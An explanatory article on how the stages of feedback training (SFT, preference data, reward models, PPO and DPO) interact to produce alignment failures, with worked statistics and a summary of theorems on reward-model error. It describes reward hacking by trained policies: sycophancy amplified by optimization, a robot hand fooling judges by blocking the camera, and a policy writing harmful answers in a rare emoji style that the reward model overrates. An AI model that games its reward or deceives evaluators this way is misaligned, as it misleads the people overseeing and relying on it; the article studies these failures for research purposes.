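# Alignment failures that arise from interactions between the stages of feedback training

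## How a model is trained from feedback

Most chat assistants are large language models, programs that take in text and compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train such a model to predict large amounts of text, then train it further on judgments of answers. The best-known method for this further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) defines RLHF as a combination of three processes: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimizing the policy against the reward model. The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The *reward model* is a second model that gives each response a numerical score.

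Training from feedback sometimes produces an assistant that behaves in ways its developers did not want. The cause may be a fault in one stage, such as careless labels, or an interaction between two stages. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what each stage takes in and passes on. The standard example of the sequence is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

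### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Pretraining alone does not make the model an assistant that answers questions. If the prompt is "Can I freeze cooked rice?", the model may well continue with three more questions about rice, because many web pages list questions that way. This section uses this invented example for every stage.

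Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this by imitation. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains to predict those answers. For InstructGPT the set came to about 13,000 prompts. Some came from customers of OpenAI's programming interface, and hired labelers wrote the rest. After SFT the model treats the rice question as a question. Its responses still vary from one draw to the next. Suppose two draws give these:

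- Answer A: "Yes. Cool it within an hour, freeze it in portions, and reheat it until it steams."
- Answer B: "Yes, cooked rice freezes well."

The model at this point, before any optimization against a reward, is called the *starting policy*. Developers save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, during training.

### Collecting preferences

A labeler now reads both answers and picks one, say A. The dataset records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the labeler's reasons. Such records are called *preference data*. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to rank four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

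Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of more model answers, which is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. However, a comparison records little information. Many labeling interfaces let people mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but the reward model usually trains only on which answer they chose. "Chosen" also means only "better than the alternative on the screen", and both answers could be wrong. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a second labeler might well have picked B for its brevity.

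The source of the answers also matters. Data are *on-policy* when the answers come from the current policy rather than from another model or an older dataset. For preference data, practitioners use the term a little loosely to include answers from the current family of models. Models differ in writing style, and Lambert reports that training works better on comparisons between answers from a closely related model than on comparisons from a mixed pool.

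### Fitting the reward model

To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took the SFT model, removed the final layer that turns its computations into token probabilities, and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and a response. The link between those numbers and the labelers' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

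Training uses the formula in reverse, to find scores that fit the labelers' choices. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeler's choice. With the scores above, a labeler who picks A adds a loss of 0.31 and a labeler who picks B adds 1.31. If labelers prefer A in 73 of 100 such comparisons, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 1. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the InstructGPT team set it so that the labelers' own demonstrations had an average score of zero.

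The formula assumes that one underlying score per response can explain everybody's choices. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that real preferences break this assumption, because people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and different annotators want different things. The fitted score is therefore a *proxy reward*, which training will maximize in place of the *true reward*, the quality that the developers care about. The proxy is only moderately accurate even at predicting labelers' choices on new comparisons. The InstructGPT reward models predicted about 72% of the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on, and about 70% for other labelers.

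### Optimizing the policy

Reinforcement learning then runs without the labelers. The training program draws a prompt (InstructGPT had about 31,000 for this stage), the policy writes a response, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 if the policy writes it, and would also score a third answer that no labeler ever saw.

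The quantity that training maximizes has two terms:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In the first term, x is a prompt, y is the policy π's response to it, and r is the reward model's score. This term pushes the policy towards whatever scores well. The second term limits how far the policy's distribution moves from that of the starting policy, π_ref, as measured by *KL divergence*. For each response sampled from the trained policy, we divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero if the policy hasn't changed. If a response has become four times as probable, its logarithm is 1.39, which at β = 0.1 reduces its reward by 0.14 points.

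Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. Without it, the best policy on paper would give the single highest-scoring response every time. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimization, the regime in which proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls. (Some of their models also had a third term, which rewarded continued good prediction of pretraining text and so protected performance on older language benchmarks.)

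The two-term objective has an exact solution, and it shows how the pieces combine. In the optimal policy,

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose the starting policy writes B three times as often as A, and A scores one point higher. With β = 1, the two answers end up about equally common. With β = 0.5, A becomes about two and a half times as common as B, and with β = 0.1, more than 7,000 times as common. A lower β means more *optimization pressure*, a stronger push towards high proxy reward. But the result also depends on the scores and the starting odds, and a response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero however high its score.

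In practice, a response the policy very rarely writes is nearly as hard to reinforce as one it never writes, because the training program can only reward responses the policy produces. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a model learning to issue search queries. Before SFT, every query was malformed and failed the format check in the same way, so the reward stayed flat. A short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples produced a mix of passes and failures, which gave reinforcement learning differences in reward to learn from.

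### Best-of-n and direct preference optimization

A reward model can also steer responses without changing the policy's parameters. In *best-of-n*, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the program keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With n = 2 and our two answers, the user gets A. A larger n selects more strongly for high scores, so n sets the optimization pressure much as β does in reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling* (mrrostam, 2025) lists another use for the scores, which is filtering a large dataset down to its high-scoring examples for SFT.

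Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, leaves out the separate reward model. They started from the exact solution above and turned it around. If an optimal policy follows from a reward, then the reward follows from the optimal policy: up to a constant for each prompt, it equals β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the constant drops out. One can put this expression in the place of r and train the policy on the preference pairs directly, with the loss

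−log σ(β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)))

where σ is the logistic function, A is the chosen answer and B the rejected one. At the outset the policy equals the reference, both logarithms are zero, and the implied chance of preferring A is 50%. If an update doubles A's probability and halves B's, then at β = 0.1 that chance rises to about 53%. Each update pushes A up and B down, and pushes harder on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round.

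DPO is simpler to run than PPO, but it still depends on earlier stages. In its basic form, the policy generates no new responses during training, so it learns only from existing preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that these pairs came from the SFT model. When the pairs came from elsewhere, the team first fine-tuned a reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch. DPO also handles the KL penalty differently from PPO. Raheja and Pochhi point out that it enforces the constraint only at the optimum, not throughout training.

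### Where one stage feeds another

The InstructGPT pipeline had more connections between its stages than the usual diagram of RLHF, in which each stage feeds only into the next.

| Output | Where it goes | What it does there |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | Preference collection | Writes most of the answers that labelers compare |
| SFT model | Reward-model fitting | Supplies the reward model's initial parameters |
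| SFT model | Reinforcement learning | Serves as starting policy and as reference for the KL penalty |
| Preference pairs | Reward-model fitting (or DPO) | Serve as the training examples |
| Reward model | Reinforcement learning (or best-of-n) | Provides the score to maximize |
| Reward model | SFT | Decides which SFT checkpoint to keep |
| Optimized policy | Preference collection | Writes some of the answers for later comparisons |

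The SFT model is used in three later stages, so changing it alters the comparisons, the reward model and the starting point of optimization together. In the last two rows, a later stage affects an earlier one. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final SFT model by its reward-model score, even though its prediction error showed that it had begun to overfit after one pass through the data. They also collected some comparisons on policies that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Casper and colleagues report that developers normally either cycle through the steps or run them at the same time.

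### How current practice differs

Pipelines in 2026 have more stages and more kinds of reward than InstructGPT's. The largest addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the response. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss-led open project whose checker compares mathematical results with known answers, runs code against test cases, and tests whether a response obeys explicit constraints. Such a program could not determine whether answer A is more helpful than answer B, but if the prompt had asked for fewer than ten words, it would pass B and fail A. Developers can do without a reward model when every task can be checked this way, as *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes for Mellum 2.

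Some training pipelines combine several feedback signals. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes verifiers for checkable tasks, a reward model that compares responses with a fixed reference answer, and, for research reports, a language model that judges them against a rubric (an explicit list of criteria). *Kimi K2* (2025) also describes having the model critique its own outputs using rubrics.

AI judges now also do much of the labeling. For the larger Apertus model, Xu and colleagues had 24 different models write answers, and a separate judge model scored each answer from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the highest average score became "chosen" and the one with the lowest "rejected", which gave 245,898 pairs. They then ran DPO online. The current policy wrote several answers to each prompt, and a smaller judge scored them for helpfulness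 alone. The best and worst answers formed a pair that updated the policy immediately, so preference collection and optimization happened in a single loop.

The source of the pairs made a clear difference in a test on the smaller Apertus model. DPO on the fixed dataset, starting from the SFT checkpoint, barely changed the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following (80.2 before, 80.0 after). Online DPO from the same checkpoint raised it to 86.1. When online DPO started from a checkpoint already trained with reinforcement learning, the score rose from 85.8 to 89.6. This gain was smaller, though that run also sampled more answers per prompt and had less room to improve.

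Long sequences of stages are now common. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report an eight-stage Amazon recipe in which each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint. The recipe starts with SFT, continues with six rounds of reinforcement learning for particular skills, and ends with RLHF using a preference reward. They put the rewards that are easiest to game towards the end, so that the policy trains on them for less time. They add that the model can still lose skills it gained early, because all eight stages update the same parameters.

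Model outputs are also reused as training data. Chang and colleagues drew their nine million SFT examples from 17 public datasets, several of which contain responses from other developers' models, including DeepSeek-R1. Lambert recounts that DeepSeek-R1's own developers sampled responses from a checkpoint late in reinforcement learning, kept the good ones, and built an SFT set of about 800,000 examples for another round of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A newer method trains separate specialist models as teachers, each with its own SFT and rewards, and then trains one final model to reproduce their skills. Kimi K3 had nine such teachers and Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten. A reward used to train one teacher can therefore shape the final model even if that reward is never computed during the final model's own training.

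## What it means for a failure to come from an interaction

In accident research, Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* separates accidents caused by the failure of a single component from accidents caused by interactions between working components. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is an example of the second kind. The spacecraft's touchdown sensors gave a brief false signal when the landing legs unfolded, and the software apparently took this for a landing and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew about the false signal, but according to *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), the software requirements did not mention it. The software followed its requirements exactly when it shut off the engines.

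In a 1999 report on aviation accidents, Ladkin gives a procedure for recognizing what he calls an *interaction failure*. An investigator lists the components of a system and finds that none of them has failed, although the system has. Ladkin's example is two flight-control computers that each wait for a message from the other before sending their own. Both wait forever, although neither has broken down. The equivalent in feedback training is a finished model that behaves badly even though the preference data, the reward model and the optimizer each meet their own requirements.

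### Three cases

Suppose an assistant flatters its users. The simplest explanation is that one component failed to meet its specification. Perhaps the labelers were told to prefer accurate answers but picked flattering ones. Anyone can find this fault by comparing a sample of labels with the instructions, without a training run.

Two components can also each meet their specifications but not work together. Investigators traced the explosion of an Ariane 5 rocket to specification and design errors in navigation software reused from Ariane 4. The same problem can occur with a reward model. Suppose one team trains it on comparisons of short answers to everyday questions, where it predicts the labels well, and another team uses it to score long programming sessions. Each team meets its target, but anyone who compares the two specifications can see the mismatch.

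In the third case, the components fit together and each passes its own test, but the whole still fails. The labels slightly favor flattery, within the tolerance that the developers set, and the optimizer keeps the KL divergence within its limit. Developers can discover only by running the complete pipeline, not by reading the specifications, that the slight bias and strong optimization together produce constant flattery. OpenAI gave a similar account of the changes behind its flattering GPT-4o update of 2025.

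### What the specification requires

Whether a failure counts as an interaction failure depends on what we require of each component. Suppose a reward model predicts labelers' choices well on held-out comparisons from the pool it trained on. During optimization, the policy starts producing a kind of answer that no labeler ever saw, and the reward model overrates it. This is an interaction failure if the reward model was only required to be accurate on the original pool, but it is the reward model's own failure if it was required to be accurate on whatever the policy would produce.

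The second requirement seems closer to what a developer wants, but nobody can test it in full before the optimization run, because what the policy will produce depends on the starting policy, on β and on the reward model itself. Lowering β could make a passing reward model fail without changing any of its parameters, so the requirement applies to the whole combination, even though it is stated as a requirement on the reward model. The first requirement is easy to test but weak, since theorists have proved that a low average error on the training data does not ensure a good policy. A compromise would be to require accuracy on all responses within a stated KL divergence of the starting policy, and to hold the optimizer to that limit.

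A failure may also stop being an interaction failure when one divides the system differently, as Ladkin concludes. Neither of his two computers has failed, but together they form a component of the flight-control system, and that component has failed. Similarly, a developer who counts the reward model and the optimizer as one "reinforcement learning stage" will find a failed stage, while a colleague who counts them separately will find an interaction. Ladkin also argues that a system's specification is one of its components. On that view, the Polar Lander's requirements were a failed component.

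Learned components make this harder. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that learned models rarely behave like ordinary software modules because they have no explicit specification of what they should do. They lack one because developers turn to machine learning precisely when they cannot write the desired behavior as program logic, as Sculley, Holt and colleagues observe in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Somebody therefore has to choose the requirement, often after the failure, and can choose one that puts the blame on a particular team.

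### A two-by-two example

Measuring interaction instead of judging components avoids part of this problem. Two factors interact statistically if the effect of changing one depends on the state of the other. Suppose a developer trains four models, one for each combination of clean or biased labels and weak or strong optimization, and counts how often each gives a flattering answer. The rates in this example are invented.

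| | Weak optimization | Strong optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 2% | 3% |
| Biased labels | 4% | 30% |

Biased labels alone raise the failure rate from 2% to 4%, and strong optimization alone raises it from 2% to 3%. If these effects added up, the model with both would fail 5% of the time. It fails 30% of the time, and the remaining 25 percentage points are the interaction. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the same calculation for trials of two treatments. It starts with the rate with both, subtracts the rate with each alone, and adds the rate with neither. Here that is 30 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 25.

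In this numerical example of the third case above, a developer who accepts any rate below 5% and tests each change separately against the baseline would approve both changes.

Now suppose the developer starts from the bad model and asks how much of the failure each factor explains. Cleaning the labels lowers the rate from 30% to 3%, a drop of 27 points. Weakening the optimization lowers it from 30% to 4%, a drop of 26. The two drops add up to 53 points, although the total rise from baseline was only 28. Removing either factor also removes the 25 points of interaction, so the sum counts them twice. A study that removes only one factor may therefore attribute nearly all of the failure to it, even though removing the other would lower the rate by almost as much.

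*Shapley values*, a method from game theory, give shares that add up to the total effect. The developer introduces the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each adds. If the biased labels come first, they add 2 points and strong optimization then adds 26. If strong optimization comes first, it adds 1 point and the labels then add 27. The average is 14.5 points for the labels and 13.5 for the optimization, for a total of 28.

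These shares hide the interaction because the method splits it equally, giving 2 + 12.5 and 1 + 12.5. Another pipeline might have failure rates of 2% at baseline, 16.5% with biased labels, 15.5% with strong optimization and 30% with both. It would have the same Shapley values but no interaction. Yet cleaning the labels would leave it with a failure rate of 15.5%, compared with 3% in the first pipeline. Anyone deciding what to fix therefore needs the four rates as well as the shares. The number of models needed to measure these rates also grows quickly with the number of stages. With two versions of each stage, testing every combination in an eight-stage recipe like Rufus-Air's would require 256 trained models.

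### Dependence on the scale

Whether an interaction exists, and how large it is, depends on how one measures failure. In a second example, the failure rate is 1% at baseline, 5% with either factor alone, and 21.5% with both. On the probability scale, the interaction is 21.5 − 5 − 5 + 1 = 12.5 points. But each factor alone multiplies the odds of failure by about 5.2, from 1:99 to 5:95, and applying that multiplier twice gives 21.5%, the combined model's rate. There is therefore no interaction on the log-odds scale, where multiplication becomes addition. If one compares ratios of probabilities, the interaction is negative, because each factor alone multiplies the rate by 5, and applying both multipliers would give 25%, which is higher than the combined model's 21.5%.

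The training objective can produce both kinds of pattern. In the optimal policy, the log-odds of one answer over another equal their log-odds under the starting policy plus the difference in their reward scores divided by β. Suppose the first factor is a starting policy that flatters more often, and the second is a reward model that overrates flattery. Each adds the same amount to the log-odds whether or not the other is present, so these two factors could produce the second set of rates.

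Label bias and optimization pressure interact on every scale used to measure the rate of flattering answers, because stronger optimization doesn't change that rate until the labels are biased. Their combined effect depends on the score advantage from biased labels divided by β, where a lower β means stronger optimization. Suppose the flattering answer starts at 1%. If clean labels give it no score advantage, its rate stays at 1% for any β. If biased labels give it an advantage of 0.2 points, its rate is 1.2% at β = 1 and 35.5% at β = 0.05.

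Epidemiologists have long disagreed about which scale to use for measuring interaction. *Distributional interaction* finds the case for the additive scale (differences between rates) persuasive when the question is whether two causes reinforce each other. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that if both factors cause the outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one scale. Claiming that two training stages interact is therefore not very informative without specifying the scale.

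The probability scale is more practical for a developer because it shows how many extra failures to expect. A difference of 12.5 points is 125,000 additional bad answers per million. Log-odds are closer to how the objective works, so they suit questions about mechanism. Neither scale settles whether the factors depend on each other causally, and *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios* warns against inferring such dependence directly from a statistical interaction. The first example shows an interaction on all three scales. Without one, its combined rate would be 5% on the additive scale and about 6% on the other two, but the actual rate is 30%.

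### Does the failure have an origin?

Many people would conclude from the first table that the flattery came from the labels and that optimization amplified it. On this view, a failure starts at one stage, and later stages pass it on or amplify it. Some alignment researchers classify failures using a similar idea. *Outer vs inner misalignment*, for instance, distinguishes failures caused primarily by wrong rewards in training from those caused primarily by *inductive biases*, the tendencies that shape how a policy generalizes from its rewards.

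Leveson rejects the search for a single root cause. She says investigators tend to pick an event because it is familiar, it departs from a standard, they know how to fix it, or naming it is politically acceptable. She sees no objective basis for calling that event the cause and the others contributory. In 1994, for example, American forces shot down a friendly helicopter over Iraq, and the official report noted that its pilots had not switched to the required radio frequency. An independent account found that their commander had exempted helicopters from the rule. Tracing the events one step further back changed the apparent cause. Biased labels can likewise be traced back to the instructions the labelers were given and to the starting policy, which wrote most of the answers they compared.

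The table gives little support to the origin view. Labels come first, but biased labels alone add only 2 points. With clean labels, strong optimization raises the failure rate from 2% to 3%, a factor of 1.5. If it had the same proportional effect with biased labels, the failure rate would be 6%, not 30%. A defender could reply that optimization amplifies only the part of the failure that the labels cause, from 2 points to 27. But the table equally supports saying that biased labels amplify the effect of optimization, from 1 point to 26, so we can't choose between the two descriptions from failure rates alone.

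A different experiment could give a good reason to attribute the flattery to the labels. The developer could reverse the bias, so that the labelers favor bluntness. If the model then becomes blunt instead of flattering, the labels determine which failure occurs and optimization determines how much of it occurs. Even then, weakening the optimization might be the better fix, because it also removes 26 of the 28 points and may be cheaper.

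The opposite view, that a failure has no origin apart from the combination, is right about 25 of the 28 points, but one factor or the other produces the remaining three alone. The view would be entirely wrong about a pipeline that fails 30% of the time with biased labels and 2% of the time with clean ones, however hard the developer optimizes. Whether a failure has an origin must therefore be determined case by case, and the finished model is poor evidence, because a model that flatters 30% of the time fits every table in this discussion. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) makes the related point that symptoms alone do not identify the mechanism of a reward failure.

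### Earlier pipelines of learned components

Engineers met these problems in other machine-learning systems well before chat assistants. Sculley and colleagues, writing at Google in 2015, summed them up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". When a second model takes a first model's badly calibrated output as input, it learns to compensate, so correcting the first model makes the second worse. When developers stack several models that compensate in this way, they can reach a point where improving any single model harms the system.

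*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured how repairs affect a system that writes captions for images. A visual detector lists words for what is in the image, a language model turns the words into candidate captions without access to the image, and a reranker picks the best candidate. To simulate a repair, the team paid people online to correct one component's output, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version. Other workers judged the captions for 1,000 images.

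| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but the reranker mattered most. Some repairs made the captions worse. Correcting only the detector's list of activities, for example, slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%. In one case the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. With the list corrected, the language model assigned too low a probability to a bear in glasses and described a person instead.

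From such cases one would expect a large interaction in the totals, but there isn't one. The three separate gains sum to 27.5 points, and repairing everything gains 29.1. Interactions in opposite directions may cancel across 1,000 images, and these runs do not separate the pairs of components. So an average near zero is no proof that the components work independently on any particular input. (The scale matters here too: with no interaction on log-odds, the full repair would have reached only 82.1%.)

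The captioning repairs left the other components unchanged. In feedback training, changing an early stage normally means retraining the later ones, and Wu and colleagues studied that situation. They define a *self-defeating improvement* as a replacement model that does better on its own test but makes a later model worse, even after the later model is retrained on the replacement's outputs.

Their case study is a system of the kind found in self-driving cars. One model compares images from two cameras to estimate distances, and a second uses the estimates to detect pedestrians. A new version of the first model reduced its test error from 1.28 to 1.21. But one type of detector got worse after being retrained on the new model's output, with its average precision falling from 34.4 to 27.6. The new estimates were better at close range but worse far away, and Wu and colleagues suspected that noisy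 images of distant pedestrians had spoiled the detector's training. They retrained it only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the same range they tested it on. With this training, switching to the new distance model raised average precision from 30.5 to 34.2.

In this two-by-two table of real results, the same upstream change lowers the score by 6.8 points with one training set and raises it by 3.7 with the other, an interaction of about 10.5 points. The result also depends on a third component, the type of detector. With a second type, trained at all distances, the same measure hardly changed (43.0 to 43.1).

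Wu and colleagues describe another problem, called *upstream compatibility error*. Two early models may make errors that cancel, so correcting one exposes the other. A feedback pipeline could have this problem if its starting policy is too terse and its reward model overrates length. A developer who fixes the terseness would get an assistant that rambles, and would probably blame the fix rather than the reward model.

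### How a survey of RLHF sorts its problems

In their survey, Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF mainly by stage. Under feedback, they list evaluators with harmful biases, tasks too difficult for people to judge, and the limited information in a comparison. Under the reward model, they list human values that no single score can represent and scores that generalize badly even from correct labels. Under the policy, they list unstable training, bad behavior in new situations, and loss of variety. For each later stage, they assume the earlier ones are sound, so the reward model can go wrong despite good feedback, and the policy can go wrong despite an accurate reward. This amounts to varying one stage while holding the others at their best, which is a sensible way to find failures within a single stage but cannot find a failure that requires two imperfect stages.

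Several of the failures that Casper and colleagues describe need at least two stages to occur. In one experiment, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of grasping it. The survey files this under feedback because the judges could not see depth. But that limitation became a problem only when optimization found a behavior that exploited it. In another example, the base model's confident answers also tend to be correct, so the reward model learns to score confidence highly and the policy then learns to sound confident. The survey files this failure under the policy, although it involves three stages.

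A fourth, much shorter group covers problems of training the reward model and the policy jointly. The first is deciding how often to collect fresh labels. If developers collect them too often, they waste information in the old ones, and if they wait too long, the policy drifts to responses on which the reward model is unreliable. The second is *auto-induced distributional shift*, where the policy changes the data on which the next reward model will train. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in those data, and features that it underrates disappear. Labelers then never see the underrated features, so they cannot correct the error. Casper and colleagues class both problems as tractable, meaning that better methods within RLHF could address them.

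Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, worked out the mathematics of this loop. They treat the policy as moving first and the reward model as responding by retraining on the policy's outputs. A policy that took the response into account would maximize

r(x, y) + s(x, y)

where r is the current score and s measures how retraining on the response would change the rewards that the policy collects. In a simplified version, s is negative for a response that the reward model overrates and positive for one that it underrates, so a far-sighted policy would discount its own exploits. Standard algorithms such as PPO leave out s and treat the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the result *alignment collapse*: the policy exploits errors in the reward model, and retraining on the exploits reinforces them.

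In a small simulation with a known true reward, standard training first approached the best behavior and then drifted away from it, although honest labels might be expected to break the loop by giving overrated responses poor marks in the next round. Collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger one improved standard training substantially. The loop and the limited reward model therefore caused the damage together, and one could describe the same runs as a capacity failure or as an interaction.

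The team also tested two corrections on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight answers and was trained on the one it selected. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, a judge model rated the first corrected policy above the standard one in 63% of untied comparisons. That correction used the source of the true preferences while selecting answers. The standard method had no access to that source, so the extra information may explain part of the advantage. The second correction estimated the reward model's errors by using successive versions of that model, and did not need the source during selection. Its lead over the standard method was much smaller, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties.

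## Mathematical results on stages that pass their own tests

A policy can be bad even if the reward model passes its accuracy test and the optimizer finds the best policy for that reward model. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* and worked out how accurate a reward model must be to rule it out. Such a proof has to state exactly what each stage's test requires, which developers rarely do.

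### Regret and error-regret mismatch

The reward model's test is its average error on the training data. The error on each prompt and response is the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward, divided by the true reward's full range. The average error is 0.1 if the reward model is off by a tenth of the range on every response, but also if it is off by the whole range on a tenth of the responses and right on the rest.

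The policy's test is its *regret*, which measures how far its average true reward falls short of the best possible:

regret = (best policy's reward − this policy's reward) / (best policy's reward − worst policy's reward)

If the best policy averages 10 points and the worst averages 0, a policy that averages 7 has a regret of 0.3. A reward model has an *error-regret mismatch* if its average error is low but the policy that maximizes its reward has high regret. Fluri and colleagues attribute such mismatches mainly to distribution shift. The average error weights each response by how often it appears in the data, which can differ from how often the policy gives that response to users.

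Lukas Fluri, the first author, gives the formal statements in a summary on the forum LessWrong. Developers set a limit ε on the average error and a limit L on the regret. The data distribution is *safe* for those limits if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. The optimizer in this definition always finds the best policy for its reward model.

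### How small the error must be

According to the first theorem, if the data give every possible prompt and response some probability, then for any regret limit above zero there is an ε small enough to make the data safe. As the average error shrinks, the error on each response must shrink too, because every response counts toward the average. Once the reward model is close enough to the true reward, optimizing it produces a policy with regret within the limit.

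The permitted error, however, is tiny. The data are safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × p_min × L

Here p_min is the probability of the rarest case in the data. The range of R is the spread of rewards for a single step, the range of J is the spread between the best and worst policies' total rewards, and γ is a discount on rewards from later steps. The factors before p_min multiply to at most 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the rarest case has a probability of one in a million and we allow a regret of 0.01, the average error must be below about 7 × 10⁻⁹. Allowing a regret of 0.1 raises this limit only to about 7 × 10⁻⁸. The team showed that the formula is tight up to a factor of √2, so it is not much stricter than necessary.

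Suppose one response is worse than the best by 1% of the range. Overrating it by slightly more than that makes it look best. If the response appears once in a million examples, this mistake adds about 10⁻⁸ to the average error, and a random test set of 10,000 examples would miss the response 99% of the time. Language models also produce far rarer responses. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

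### A rare style, worked by hand

Fluri illustrates the danger with a chatbot that is asked for harmful instructions. Developers train the reward model to favor refusals, but the training data contain few harmful answers in unusual styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. The numbers below are invented for this example.

| Response | Share of the data | True reward | Reward model's score |
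|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Plain harmful answer | 39.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer with emoji | 0.5% | 0 | 1.2 |

The reward model is wrong only about the emoji style. Its average error is 0.005 × 1.2 = 0.006, or 0.6% of the range, and it correctly ranks a refusal and a harmful answer drawn from these data 98.75% of the time. Yet the policy that maximizes the model's score writes every answer in the emoji style, which gives it a true reward of 0 and a regret of 1, the worst possible.

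Under the general theorem, a data distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least L and its responses together make up less than ε of the data. In the example, with an error limit ε of 1%, the emoji policy qualifies because its responses make up 0.5% of the data.

Collecting more emoji examples could repair this reward model, but there are other languages, ciphers and spellings, and extra data on one style leaves a smaller share for the rest. Suppose the error limit is ε, and at least 1/ε policies have a regret of L or more, with no two ever producing the same response. Then no data distribution is safe. These policies' shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so with an error limit of 1% and 100 such policies, at least one covers no more than 1%. Fluri argues that these conditions are not that uncommon for chatbots, because a chatbot can answer a harmful request in many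 styles.

### What the KL penalty changes

RLHF also applies a KL penalty, which might be expected to prevent this. One of the theorems for penalized training is also positive. If the data cover everything and the error is small enough, the trained policy has lower regret than the starting policy, unless the starting policy was already the best answer to the penalized problem with the true reward. This guarantees only an improvement on the starting policy, which may have been poor.

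The negative theorem is specific to RLHF. Comparisons between the starting policy's own responses are unsafe data, even with the KL penalty, if every prompt has a response with low true reward that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. Fluri expects real language models to meet this condition, because they put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of all responses.

The emoji example shows how this can happen. If the starting policy writes the three responses in the proportions of the table, the formula for the optimal policy gives these results:

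| β | Refusals | Emoji answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 79.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.05 | 68.7% | 31.3% |
| 0.02 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The penalty works well at β = 0.1, where training with a flawed reward model cuts the regret from 40% to about 6%. But the theorem has to hold for every reward model within the error limit. A reward model that scores emoji answers at 2 instead of 1.2 has an average error of 1%, and training with it at β = 0.1 gives emoji answers 99.5% of the probability. If emoji answers are a hundred times rarer, a score of 2.5 has the same effect, and the average error is only 0.0125%. As a response gets rarer, the score it needs to overcome the penalty grows logarithmically, while its weight in the average error falls in direct proportion. For any fixed β, overscoring a sufficiently rare response can therefore overcome the penalty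 while adding almost nothing to the average error.

### Which stage is at fault?

In the emoji example, the labels are correct, the reward model stays within its error limit, and the optimizer finds the policy that maximizes its objective. Every component meets its specification, unless we apply the stricter requirement from the previous section that the reward model be accurate on whatever the policy will produce.

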